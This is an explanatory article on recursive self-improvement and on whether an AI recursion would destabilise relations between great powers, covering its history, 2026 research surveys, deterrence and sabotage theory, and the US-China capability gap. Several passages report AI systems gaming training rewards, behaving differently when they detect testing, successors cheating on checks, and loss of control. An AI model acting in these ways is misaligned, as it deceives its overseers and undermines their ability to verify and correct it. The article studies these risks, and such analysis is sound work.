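# Recursive self-improvement as a destabilising process in AI strategy

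## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which in turn do the same. Computer scientists have discussed versions of the idea since the 1950s, mostly as a thought experiment. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI reported early signs of RSI in their own work. By then, national security writers had begun to ask whether a state that started the process would frighten its rivals into attacking.

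In one round of recursive self-improvement, a laboratory has a model that can do some of the work of its human researchers. The model writes training code, prepares data, runs experiments and reads the results. This work produces an improvement, such as a training method that gets more out of the same chips, and the laboratory uses it to train a new model, which then takes over the research. The process is recursive only if the new model is better at AI research in particular, since a model that only writes better essays adds nothing to the next round. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026), a study of how researchers test claims of self-improvement, cites a survey that makes the same distinction. A system that improves a single answer, or even keeps an improvement permanently, does not count as recursively self-improving under the survey's definition unless its capacity to make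 further improvements has grown.

In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used a bond to explain the effect of such a loop. A bond that pays $10 a year yields $30 after three years if the owner spends each payment. If the owner buys more bonds with each payment, the holding grows at a rate proportional to its size. The first case is linear growth, y = m·t, and the second is exponential growth, the solution to dy/dt = m·y. The example shows only that feedback changes the shape of the curve, and Yudkowsky did not believe that an equation this simple could describe a real self-improving AI.

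Feedback can also die out. If each neutron in a nuclear chain reaction leads to 1.0006 new ones on average, the number of neutrons grows about 400-fold over ten thousand generations. If the average is 0.9994, only a quarter of one percent of them remain. Yudkowsky gave two examples of software whose self-improvement died out. A compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) can optimise itself once and become perhaps 50% faster, but it never improves again. EURISKO, an early AI program that modified its own rules of thumb, made a few useful changes to itself and then stopped making progress.

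### From a machine that rewrites itself to a population of researchers

Alan Turing (1951) suggested in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a BBC radio talk, that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Hall (2007) notes in *Self-improving AI* that self-improvement was among the topics proposed for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name.

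In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good made the argument that people still cite. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, provided it stayed docile.

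This argument starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything, which is a far higher bar than a system that is good at AI research. It also assumes that each gain in intelligence brings a comparable gain in the ability to design intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers named that assumption the proportionality thesis in 2010, and it is one of about three dozen entries that Tom Cunningham (2026) collected in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*. By 2007, Hall reports, sceptics called the belief that a system could improve itself indefinitely the "bootstrap fallacy", and half a century of failed attempts supported their view.

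Yudkowsky's version is narrower and more mechanical than Good's. Suppose a programmer asks a sophisticated AI to write a chess program. Writing it doesn't change how the AI thinks. Now suppose the programmer asks for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. The AI itself runs on such an algorithm, so it can install the result in itself and think better from then on. Yudkowsky argues that this has no precedent in human history, because people invented farming and science with brains that stayed roughly constant. He called it "rewriting your own source code in RAM" and expected it either to fizzle or to carry an AI far past human ability within weeks or hours.

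This picture assumed an AI with readable parts. The wiki page *recursive self improvement* on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of this discussion, describes a "seed AI" designed from the start to improve itself, and predicts that self-improvement would be harder for neural networks. The leading systems of the 2020s are neural networks, whose abilities are encoded in billions of numerical weights set by training. Neither their makers nor the models can read those weights the way a programmer reads code.

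*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term "intelligence recursion" for fully autonomous AI research and development, in which a population of AIs designs the next generation. The older idea was of a single AI editing itself. The paper gives the example of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human pace and is copied 10,000 times, which in theory would match the work of a million researchers. It argues that even if the actual speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

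### Why the change of meaning matters

In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Simon Lermen objects to calling the new process "recursive self-improvement" because its implications differ from those of the process the term originally described.

The first difference is speed. An AI that understands its own workings and edits them directly has a very short feedback loop, and Lermen thinks a fast takeoff is very likely in that case. Automated researchers working on neural networks would do roughly what human researchers do now. They would curate data, tune settings, build practice tasks with automatic scoring, and wait for test results. Lermen still expects this kind of automation to speed up AI development a great deal, but does not think Yudkowsky's conclusion automatically applies to it.

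The difference in speed comes from a difference in self-knowledge. An AI may have evidence that its working memory is too small for research but no idea how to enlarge it. Self-knowledge also affects the AI's goals. An AI that understands how its preferences are encoded has some chance of carrying them intact into its next version, while one that trains an opaque successor faces the same alignment problem as a human company, that of getting a trained system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Each generation could drift further from the first. Lermen adds that a more capable successor might learn to cheat on practice tasks built by a less capable predecessor.

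A forum discussion, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, makes a similar distinction between "easy" RSI, where AIs doing research build other AIs, and "hard" RSI, where an AI changes its own architecture and keeps its memories and goals. The opening post concludes that hard RSI carries no danger of misalignment because there is no successor. One commenter asks how a new version of oneself differs from a successor, and is told that hard RSI assumes the goals stay the same. This makes the conclusion true by definition but leaves open whether any real system could keep its goals while changing its architecture. Lermen's claim that self-understanding may make goals easier to preserve is more modest and more defensible.

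The distinction between the two senses may not be permanent either. Lermen thinks that automated researchers could eventually discover more interpretable architectures, in which case the newer process would lead to the older one. Lermen also expects both to end, by default, in humans losing control. But the newer process depends on training runs and experiments, so the 2008 timetable of weeks or hours cannot be assumed to apply to it without a separate argument.

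### Four things that people run together

AI-assisted research is AI development in which humans still set the direction and judge the results, however much of the work AI does. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a clear case from 2026 in issue 467 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. Researchers from Princeton, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results as conference submissions. The agents solved the engineering problems, but the authors rejected both of the agents' papers, one of them strongly, for poorly motivated experiments and a lack of novelty. The agents had settled early on a narrow line of work and had trouble abandoning it.

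This evidence comes from two papers and one model, so it will soon be out of date. The same newsletter reports that an internal OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Clark gives two possible readings of that result, one of which is that AI can now solve extremely hard problems once people have chosen the direction. On that reading, even spectacular work can still count as AI-assisted, because the term depends on who chooses the direction.

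RSI begins when AI systems take over from humans in directing the development of a new AI system, and that system then directs the development of the next. For example, GPT-5 might train GPT-6 without human researchers, and GPT-6 might then train its own successor the same way. The nearest published case is A-Evolve-Training, a system described in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026). It ran the whole post-training of a model with 30 billion parameters, the later stage that refines a model after its main training. Over several weeks and four rounds, with no human in the loop, it proposed changes to data and methods, launched the runs, read the evaluations and decided what to keep. The resulting model scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where it placed eighth of roughly 4,000 and the best human entry scored 0.87.

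Partway through the campaign, the system's internal score was reaching record highs while its performance on the outside test did not improve. The system then changed its search to penalise candidates with high internal scores. Chen and colleagues regard this as the most striking part, since a bad metric usually ruins such loops. However, people had still specified the objective and the space of options. Full RSI would also require the improved model to run the next campaign, and to do so more effectively.

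An intelligence explosion is a very fast rise in capability that RSI might cause. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a decade of progress in one year, which would be the start of an explosion if the pace held. They make this conditional on rounds of self-improvement coming fast enough and not quickly levelling off. EURISKO shows, on a tiny scale, that a program can improve itself without causing an intelligence explosion.

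Superintelligence is a level of capability at which AI is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A machine that outdid every mathematician but was mediocre at everything else would not qualify. No superintelligence exists, but Hendrycks and colleagues compare humans trying to contain one with three-year-olds trying to contain an adult. Human researchers could in principle build a superintelligence without recursive self-improvement, and recursive self-improvement could stall well below that level.

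### Two senses in one company's announcements

Much of the public argument in 2026 has mixed up a strong claim about recursive self-improvement with a much weaker one. Clark separates them in a June newsletter that Cunningham quotes. In the "maximalist" version, an AI system is smart enough to design its own successor autonomously. In the "prosaic" version, the productivity of AI laboratories begins to speed up, and the speed-up compounds.

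Both versions appear in what Anthropic has told the press. In May, Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported a maximalist forecast from Clark, who put the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 above 60%. The same article also applied the term RSI in the prosaic sense, to the company's "early signs" of AI helping to speed up AI research. The data Anthropic published a month later on faster coding, debugging and research, covered in Axios's *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), also fit the prosaic sense. But the company's own essay that month, by Clark and Marina Favaro, reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its successor fully autonomously, and says "we are not there yet".

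Some of the disagreement goes away once the senses of the term are separated. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites observers who stressed the gap between agents that carry out human engineers' requests and agents that manage the entire effort. One doubter, Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, pointed to shortages of data and computing power. A person can hold those doubts about the maximalist version and still accept every figure the laboratories have published.

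In the prosaic sense of recursive self-improvement, gains must compound, meaning that this year's speed-up helps produce next year's. If AI tools made every engineer twice as fast and the gain stopped there, that would be a one-time boost, like the self-optimising compiler's. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* cites a review that found only limited evidence of improvement that persists and compounds.

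### Sorting the claims on two axes

Chen and colleagues offer a more detailed classification, based on 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026, three quarters of them from 2026. They place the methods on two axes, one of which is what the system improves.

| What improves | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in deployment | A model criticises and rewrites its own draft | 393 |
| The model's policy, through a training phase | A model trains on data that it generated itself | 340 |
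| The evaluator that defines "better" | A stronger automatic judge scores the answers | 318 |
| The research process | Google's AlphaEvolve finds faster code for AI computing | 139 |

The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety.

The other axis is the degree of human oversight. At one end, a person reviews each change. In the middle, which the survey calls "human-on-the-loop", an automatic check such as a test suite scores the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. At the other end, the system generates, checks and applies its own improvements with no human review.

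Almost all the published work falls in the middle. One example is AlphaEvolve, whose discoveries Google's engineers have used to speed up matrix multiplication, schedule data centres and simplify chip circuits, so AI output already feeds back into AI development. AlphaEvolve relies on a program that scores each candidate automatically. Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement generally works best where such a reliable checker exists, above all in code and mathematics, and degrades where quality is a matter of judgement. Choosing which research questions to ask is the hardest case, because a system can score very well while answering the wrong question.

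The far end of the axis is nearly empty, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Chen and colleagues could survey only published research, and they acknowledge that the most advanced work happens inside companies. In addition, a single annotator sorted the research, mostly with keyword rules.

They also set a high bar for RSI. They distinguish bounded self-refinement, where a system improves against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended RSI, where the system also changes the standard or the process of improvement and no fixed reference point remains. A laboratory whose AIs built ever stronger successors might fall short of that bar if people kept using one unchanging set of tests, but that probably wouldn't reassure a rival government much.

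### Deterrence and stability

The strategic debate about RSI uses vocabulary from the nuclear age. Deterrence means preventing an adversary from acting by threatening a response that would harm them more than the act could benefit them. It works only if the adversary knows which acts would trigger the response and believes it would follow.

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is the best-known case. Two nuclear powers each keep enough weapons safe from a surprise attack, for instance on submarines, to destroy the other side in return, so neither can gain by striking first. Hendrycks and colleagues partly credit this arrangement for the absence of nuclear war, but note that the Cuban Missile Crisis came close to causing one. MAD depends on the ability to retaliate, which a new technology could remove, such as a sensor network that located every submarine or a missile defence that stopped the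 surviving warheads. The United States tried and failed to build such a defence with the Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s.

In a preventive attack, a state strikes a rival that is growing stronger but is not about to attack, because the state expects to be worse off if it waits. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and both countries became established nuclear powers.

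Strategic stability means that no major power has a strong incentive to attack first or to race for dominance. It can fail when striking first would disarm the other side. It can also fail when nobody could win by striking today, but one side expects the other to pull so far ahead that today is its last chance to act. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that an intelligence recursion could cause the second kind of failure. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage a dangerous AI project before it succeeds.

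## The case that it is the main threat to stability between great powers

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state running an intelligence recursion could harm its rivals in two ways. It might keep control of the resulting AI and use it to dominate everyone else, or it might lose control and endanger everyone, including itself. Because both outcomes are bad for rivals, they have a reason to stop the process before anyone knows how it will turn out.

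### How a lead of a few months could become decisive

The paper's example of a decade of progress in one year assumes 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace, which is nominally equal to a million human researchers. In a podcast that covers a similar example, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks guesses that OpenAI has about 200 researchers. The paper's AI workforce would be 5,000 times as large. Hendrycks and colleagues suppose that this extra labour would speed up progress only tenfold, so they have already allowed for a great deal of waste.

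The illustration also depends on other assumptions. The AI has to be good at the whole job, including choosing research questions, which Chen and colleagues identified as the hardest part to automate. Its owner needs enough chips to run both the copies and the experiments they design, because a researcher who thinks 100 times faster still has to wait for a training run to finish. The copies have to come up with different ideas even though they start out identical. The tenfold pace also has to last the whole year, but it might slow after a few months.

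If the pace does last, a small lead matters more. Suppose, with invented figures, that one state starts a recursion three months before its rival can, and that the process runs at ten times the ordinary pace. In those three months the leader makes as much progress as it would in thirty months at the ordinary pace. If the rival then starts a recursion at the same pace, it stays three months behind on the calendar, but that delay now equals thirty months of ordinary progress. If the rival can't start one, the gap grows by nine months of ordinary progress every month.

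Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state with a recursion under way could leap ahead to superintelligence. They are answering Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja add that most of the leading AI companies are planning for such a recursion. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Company plans are weak evidence that a recursion would work, since companies have an incentive to impress investors. But a foreign intelligence service will read those plans too, and its government may not want to risk its security by assuming the companies are wrong.

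A lead in AI research would alarm a rival's generals most if it turned into a lead in weapons. Hendrycks's main candidates for such weapons are a way to find hidden submarines and missile launchers, and an effective missile defence, both familiar threats to nuclear deterrence. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks concedes that complete power over the world would probably require a way around that deterrence, and calls this "a high bar". Hendrycks and Khoja therefore put more weight on the rate of invention than on any particular weapon, because a state with vastly better AI could develop and field new weapons faster than its rivals could respond to the old ones.

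Nobody knows whether even a superintelligence could develop a weapon that defeats nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks argues on the podcast that anyone who expects superintelligence to leave the military balance unchanged is betting that no destabilising breakthroughs remain to be found, and he doesn't think governments will take that bet. The paper also makes a more modest claim that doesn't depend on a superweapon. It says that even a recursion that fell short of an intelligence explosion might outpace rivals enough to give one state technological dominance for years.

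### How it could end in loss of control

Engineers usually make a technology safe by trying it, watching it fail and fixing it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this method won't work in the later stages of a recursion, because repeated large-scale tests would risk causing the disaster they are meant to prevent. Existing safeguards are also only partly reliable on existing systems. The researchers conclude that if people start a recursion at full speed, loss of control is "highly likely and the default".

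The danger comes partly from full autonomy, which leaves little room for human checks. A laboratory could have people approve each new generation, but every pause for approval would lose some of the speed that made the process attractive. A government that believes its rival is three months behind has a strong reason to shorten the pauses.

Hendrycks and colleagues judge loss of control "highly likely", but the evidence is mixed. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. They also point to more direct signs. Some AI systems have knowingly broken rules in pursuit of the rewards used in their training. Leading models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes behave differently, which makes it harder to establish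 that a system is safe before giving it more freedom. But nobody has yet run a process of recursive self-improvement, and none of this evidence shows how probable loss of control would be if someone did. Rendall and colleagues treat the question as open.

The strategic argument would still hold if catastrophe were much less than "highly likely". A rival government has no say in how the recursion is run and gains nothing if it goes well, so it would find even a modest chance of catastrophe hard to accept.

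### Why a state might run the risk anyway

Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk would be acceptable, and Compton set the limit at three in a million. The calculated risk was lower, so the test went ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate a 10% or higher risk of losing control of AI, which is over 30,000 times Compton's limit. They compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which treated defeat by an adversary as worse than nuclear war.

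Compton also had physicists who could calculate whether the atmosphere would burn. Officials in an AI race would have no comparable calculation for recursive self-improvement, so an official who wants to go ahead will probably find an expert with a reassuring estimate.

An example shows how a government could decide to accept a double-digit risk of catastrophe. Two evenly matched states each value a safe victory in the race at 1 and a safe defeat at 0, and C is how much worse a catastrophe is than defeat. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure that *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) bases on surveys of AI researchers. The rest of the example is invented, and simpler than the paper's model.

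Suppose first that the rival has paused. If the state also pauses, it keeps an even chance of a safe victory later, worth 0.5. If it races alone, it wins unless there is a catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Racing is therefore better only if C is below about 2.3. A leader who thinks defeat is as bad as annihilation sets C at zero, and would race at any risk of catastrophe below 50%.

Now suppose the rival will race whatever happens. If the first state pauses, the rival either wins or causes a catastrophe, so pausing is worth −0.15C. If the first state races too, and the overall risk stays at 15%, racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15C. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases, so the state races however large C is. When C is above about 2.8, it races even though it expects to end up worse off than if the rival had won without a catastrophe.

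Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, derives a similar result from a more realistic model, in which each side chooses when to deploy its AI. Under some conditions, which Tan calls the "suicide region", states deploy at an expected loss. Tan finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. Tan also expects that smaller AI disasters would not slow a race, because they would leave the prize for winning intact.

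Roussel and colleagues reach a more hopeful result, because in their model a state's caution can affect the outcome. If both states regard loss of control as bad enough, both pause. If they regard it as somewhat less bad, they may both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears that the other will cheat. A state with a large lead may even pause while its rival races, since it still has a good chance of winning safely. The states are most likely to race when they are nearly level and see the winner's advantage as large.

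So the prediction about double-digit risks holds if leaders are sure that the rival will go ahead regardless and that coming second means subjection. It is much weaker if they think the rival would stop when they did. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this by limiting the prediction to a world without coordination, and they want states to keep their risk tolerance close to Compton's.

### A rival loses either way

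In *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME essay from the week the paper came out, Hendrycks and colleagues ask American readers to imagine that Beijing has overtaken the American laboratories and is on the verge of a "recursively-improving superintelligence". They argue that the United States would face a threat to its existence whether or not Beijing could control it, and might reasonably threaten to sabotage Chinese data centres. They expect Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin to reason the same way about an American project.

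Better safety research may therefore fail to calm a rival. Suppose a rival government puts the chance that a US recursion ends in loss of control at 20%, and the chance that it ends in US dominance at 40%. The remaining 40% covers harmless outcomes, such as a recursion that stalls. American researchers then make a breakthrough in control, and the rival cuts its estimate for loss of control to 5%. The table shows two ways the rival might redistribute those 15 points. All the numbers are invented.

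| The rival's estimate | Loss of control | US dominance | Neither | Total threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the breakthrough | 20% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| After, if all 15 points go to dominance | 5% | 55% | 40% | 60% |
| After, if the points split evenly | 5% | 47.5% | 47.5% | 52.5% |

A worried government would probably assume something closer to the middle row. An AI capable enough to escape a superpower's control would also be a formidable weapon if it obeyed. In that case, the rival still expects to lose after the breakthrough, but to a superpower armed with the AI rather than to an AI that has escaped.

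In the table, the two threats are equally bad, but not every government would see them that way. Suppose the rival considers loss of control twice as bad as foreign domination, because a dominated country at least survives. Then the expected harm in the middle row is about a fifth lower than it was before the breakthrough, so safety research would reassure the rival somewhat. But the breakthrough could also raise the rival's overall danger, from 30% to 48%, if it increased the chance that Washington would start a recursion from 50% to 80%.

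Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a friendly government would have reason for grave concern about a recursion, because loss of control would threaten it too. But for an ally that trusts the United States and isn't worried about American dominance, better control would cut the danger from 20% to 5%. Better control therefore reassures allies far more than it does rivals.

The leading state would have to make its own dominance less likely to reassure a rival, and a promise is hard to believe when the AI would remove the means of enforcing it. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, suggests that the United States could give its AI systems a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, but doubts that anything the country said beforehand would bind it once it had overwhelming power. Hendrycks thinks that states might eventually accept a recursion if it took place under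 a multilateral arrangement or if they clearly shared its benefits.

### Why a rival would act before the recursion finished

A state that waits until a rival has a superintelligence may no longer be able to counter it. States therefore have a reason to sabotage a rival's project preventively, while it still depends on data centres, power supplies and human staff.

No great power has acted on that logic against an AI project. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why one might not. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might fail to destroy the programme. And since both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, it is hard to imagine either going to war over what looks like a harmless civilian activity. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think a state might do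 so again if it expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage. They consider this especially likely if it became clear that the rival's leading AIs were undergoing an intelligence explosion.

Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and gives each a rough personal probability. China would expect the United States to disempower it almost totally if the United States alone had superintelligence (70%). If so, China would take action that set back American AI by at least six months (60%). If China did that, the United States would back down rather than risk a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, stops the United States from building superintelligence alone.

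Hendrycks and colleagues write with near-certainty that superpowers "will not accept" a large disadvantage in AI. A one-in-four chance is much lower, but still high enough that any government should plan for it. Delaney separates the forecast that states will behave this way from the recommendation that they should, and notes that the paper defends both.

Russia might be quicker to act than China because it has little hope of building a superintelligence first, so it gives up less by disrupting everyone else. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that countries with weak AI programmes might even prefer outright war if they could neither sabotage the leading projects nor steal their best models.

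### The outcomes of a US superintelligence project

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues use a tree of outcomes to argue against such a project, which they suggest might move chips and top researchers to a compound in the desert.

The first branch is whether China sabotages the project. If it does, the American bid for a monopoly has led directly to a confrontation. If not, the next branch is which country pulls ahead, since a crash programme in one could prompt a faster one in the other. The branches after that are whether the leader controls its recursion and whether the recursion produces a superweapon.

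| Who pulls ahead | Control lost | Control kept, superweapon built | Control kept, no superweapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Omnicide | The United States crushes China | Escalation |
| China | Omnicide | China crushes the United States | Escalation |

"Omnicide" means the death of everyone. The last column shows escalation even though the balance of power has changed little. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that Beijing would still condemn the failed attempt to gain a monopoly as a grave provocation. They describe extreme escalation as the typical result of such a project.

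Only one outcome in the tree gives the United States the monopoly the project was meant to win. To reach it, the project must escape sabotage, stay ahead of China, remain under control and produce a superweapon. The tree has no probabilities, but even an 80% chance at each of these four steps would give the United States only a 41% chance of reaching that outcome.

The tree is less convincing as a complete list of what could happen. It leaves out the possibility that the United States builds a superintelligence, refrains from crushing anyone and negotiates from strength, and the possibility that an AI escapes control and does great damage without killing everybody. It also follows only the decision to build. An advocate of the project would ask for a second tree that starts with the United States holding back while China goes ahead, because building can be a bad gamble and still be better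 than letting China go ahead alone. The paper's answer is that the United States could hold back and still stop China by threatening to sabotage its project.

Hendrycks also thinks secrecy would not protect the project. He says on the podcast that satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert, and that people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

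Under MAIM, a government that expects rivals to sabotage a threatening AI project has less reason to invest in it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this will happen without a treaty because large AI projects are hard to hide and protect. The data centres are huge, give off a lot of heat and would take years longer to build underground. The companies' security is weak against a determined foreign government.

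The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state acts to stop a rival from finishing a project, rather than retaliating afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran from developing a nuclear weapon. Because the aim is prevention, the saboteur doesn't have to reveal itself. A project that keeps failing for unexplained reasons is a poor investment whoever is responsible.

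Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible actions from mild to severe on an escalation ladder, which helps each side judge how serious a move is. The ladder runs from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centres or their power plants, and finally wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI. They want both sides to know the ladder in advance, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a war. They consider physical strikes probably unnecessary, and want states to become better at cyberattacks partly to avoid such strikes.

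The safeguards that Hendrycks and colleagues propose include building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. States would also avoid fortifying them, because a state that made its AI project invulnerable would look as if it were preparing to dominate. This second proposal has a precedent in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences so that each would remain vulnerable to the other.

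MAIM would be intolerable if it put every data centre at risk, since hospitals, banks and ordinary users depend on them. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable uses such as consumer AI services. AI-assisted research also falls outside their definition of an intelligence recursion. But Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would clearly be warranted if a huge number of AIs were engineering the next generation fully autonomously.

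The same chips can answer customers' questions one month and run a recursion the next. A satellite can photograph the building but can't show what the software is doing or who is making the decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will push states to accept inspections, since a government that runs only harmless services would want to prove it. They suggest that an AI inspector could examine the code on site and report only whether the facility was complying, without revealing commercial or military secrets, though they call this idea speculative.

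They intend the standoff to give states some years, not decades, to develop inspections good enough to replace espionage and sabotage. According to Delaney, they hope the United States and China will raise their AI capabilities slowly and together, each still able to halt the other.

### One threat among several

*Superintelligence Strategy* covers other dangers besides recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that terrorists could use AI to make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure, that economic power will come to depend on access to AI chips, and that societies will gradually hand over decisions to automated systems until they can no longer take them back. Deterring recursion belongs to only one of the three parts of their strategy. The other two are nonproliferation, which would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists, and competitiveness, which includes making chips and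 drones domestically.

Most of these dangers would not give one great power a reason to attack another. Biological weapons could kill on an enormous scale, but Hendrycks said on the podcast with Frazier and colleagues that AI with expert skill in virology would probably not lead superpowers to sabotage each other. Such weapons appeal mainly to terrorists and weak states, so Washington and Beijing have a common interest in stopping their spread. Gradual dependence on AI happens inside each society, and bombing a foreign data centre would not reverse it. An economic lead can create serious rivalry, but it usually grows slowly enough for the other side to adjust.

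The threat from superweapons is harder to separate from the threat from recursion. A specialised AI that could track every submarine would threaten nuclear deterrence even if it had never done any AI research, and human engineers might build it. Recursion adds to this danger because it could produce several such breakthroughs quickly, with little warning of what they would be. It also brings a risk of losing control that a submarine tracker does not pose.

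Rivals would ultimately fear one state alone having a superintelligence. If human researchers got there slowly, over twenty years, other states would have time to copy the work, steal it or bargain over it. Recursion matters because it could take that time away. The original paper leaves much of this implicit. Hendrycks and Khoja are more explicit in their essay, calling recursion the "most plausible path to AI dominance" and a specific activity to deter, while rejecting AGI as too vague a threshold. When sharing the essay, Khoja commented that it perhaps makes the case for deterrence better than the paper did.

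All this supports the claim that, of the AI developments these authors discuss, recursion is the most likely to convince a great power that it must act now or lose the ability to act at all. That motive does not make recursion the most probable cause of a war, because Rendall and colleagues describe several other routes to one. AI could shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, or tempt a declining nuclear power to automate its launch orders. It could also make military strength so hard to measure that both sides go to war expecting to win.

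Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its own. Hendrycks said in March 2025 that many forecasters put the chance of a Chinese invasion within the decade at 20% or more. A war over Taiwan could begin for reasons that long predate AI, but recursive self-improvement that depended on Taiwanese chips would give both sides another reason to fight. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make such a war more likely.

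## The case that it would not give one state a decisive lead

Rivals have a reason to attack a state's recursive self-improvement project only if they expect to fall hopelessly behind. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that rivals would fall that far behind. They agree with Hendrycks and colleagues that an AI race could end in catastrophe, including through loss of control, but they doubt that it would give one state dominance, which requires a large difference in power between the leading state and everyone else.

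In a later review, Delaney argues that reaching superintelligence a week early would not make a country supreme, because what matters is the gap in capability. If Chinese AI stays nearly as good as American AI, China will probably remain a great power. A commenter defending *Superintelligence Strategy* beneath Wildeford and Delaney's critique accepts this, but replies that a recursion could widen a small gap. How much it would widen depends on how close the rival is when the recursion starts and how much the recursion speeds up progress. A three-month lead would be worth thirty months of ordinary progress if the recursion made progress ten times faster, but only six if it doubled the pace.

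### How far apart the two countries are

In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months.

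In 2026 the gap between American and Chinese AI seemed to be narrowing. Much of the evidence compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and which Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have led in developing. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, charts how many months earlier a closed model reached the same score as each open one. The lag fell from almost ten months in December 2024 to about two to three and a half months for the best open models of mid-2026. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026. Stanford's AI Index put the top American and Chinese models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). That figure measures performance, so it doesn't show how long China would need to catch up.

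Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026. It beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, but beat Claude Fable 5 on only 12, as scaling01 (2026) reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* About ten weeks earlier, Dario Amodei had put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The benchmark results and Amodei's estimate could both be right, because a model can do well on general benchmarks and still lag at hacking.

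Published scores may also make the follower look closer to the leader than it is. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison based on 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, sometimes without meaning to.

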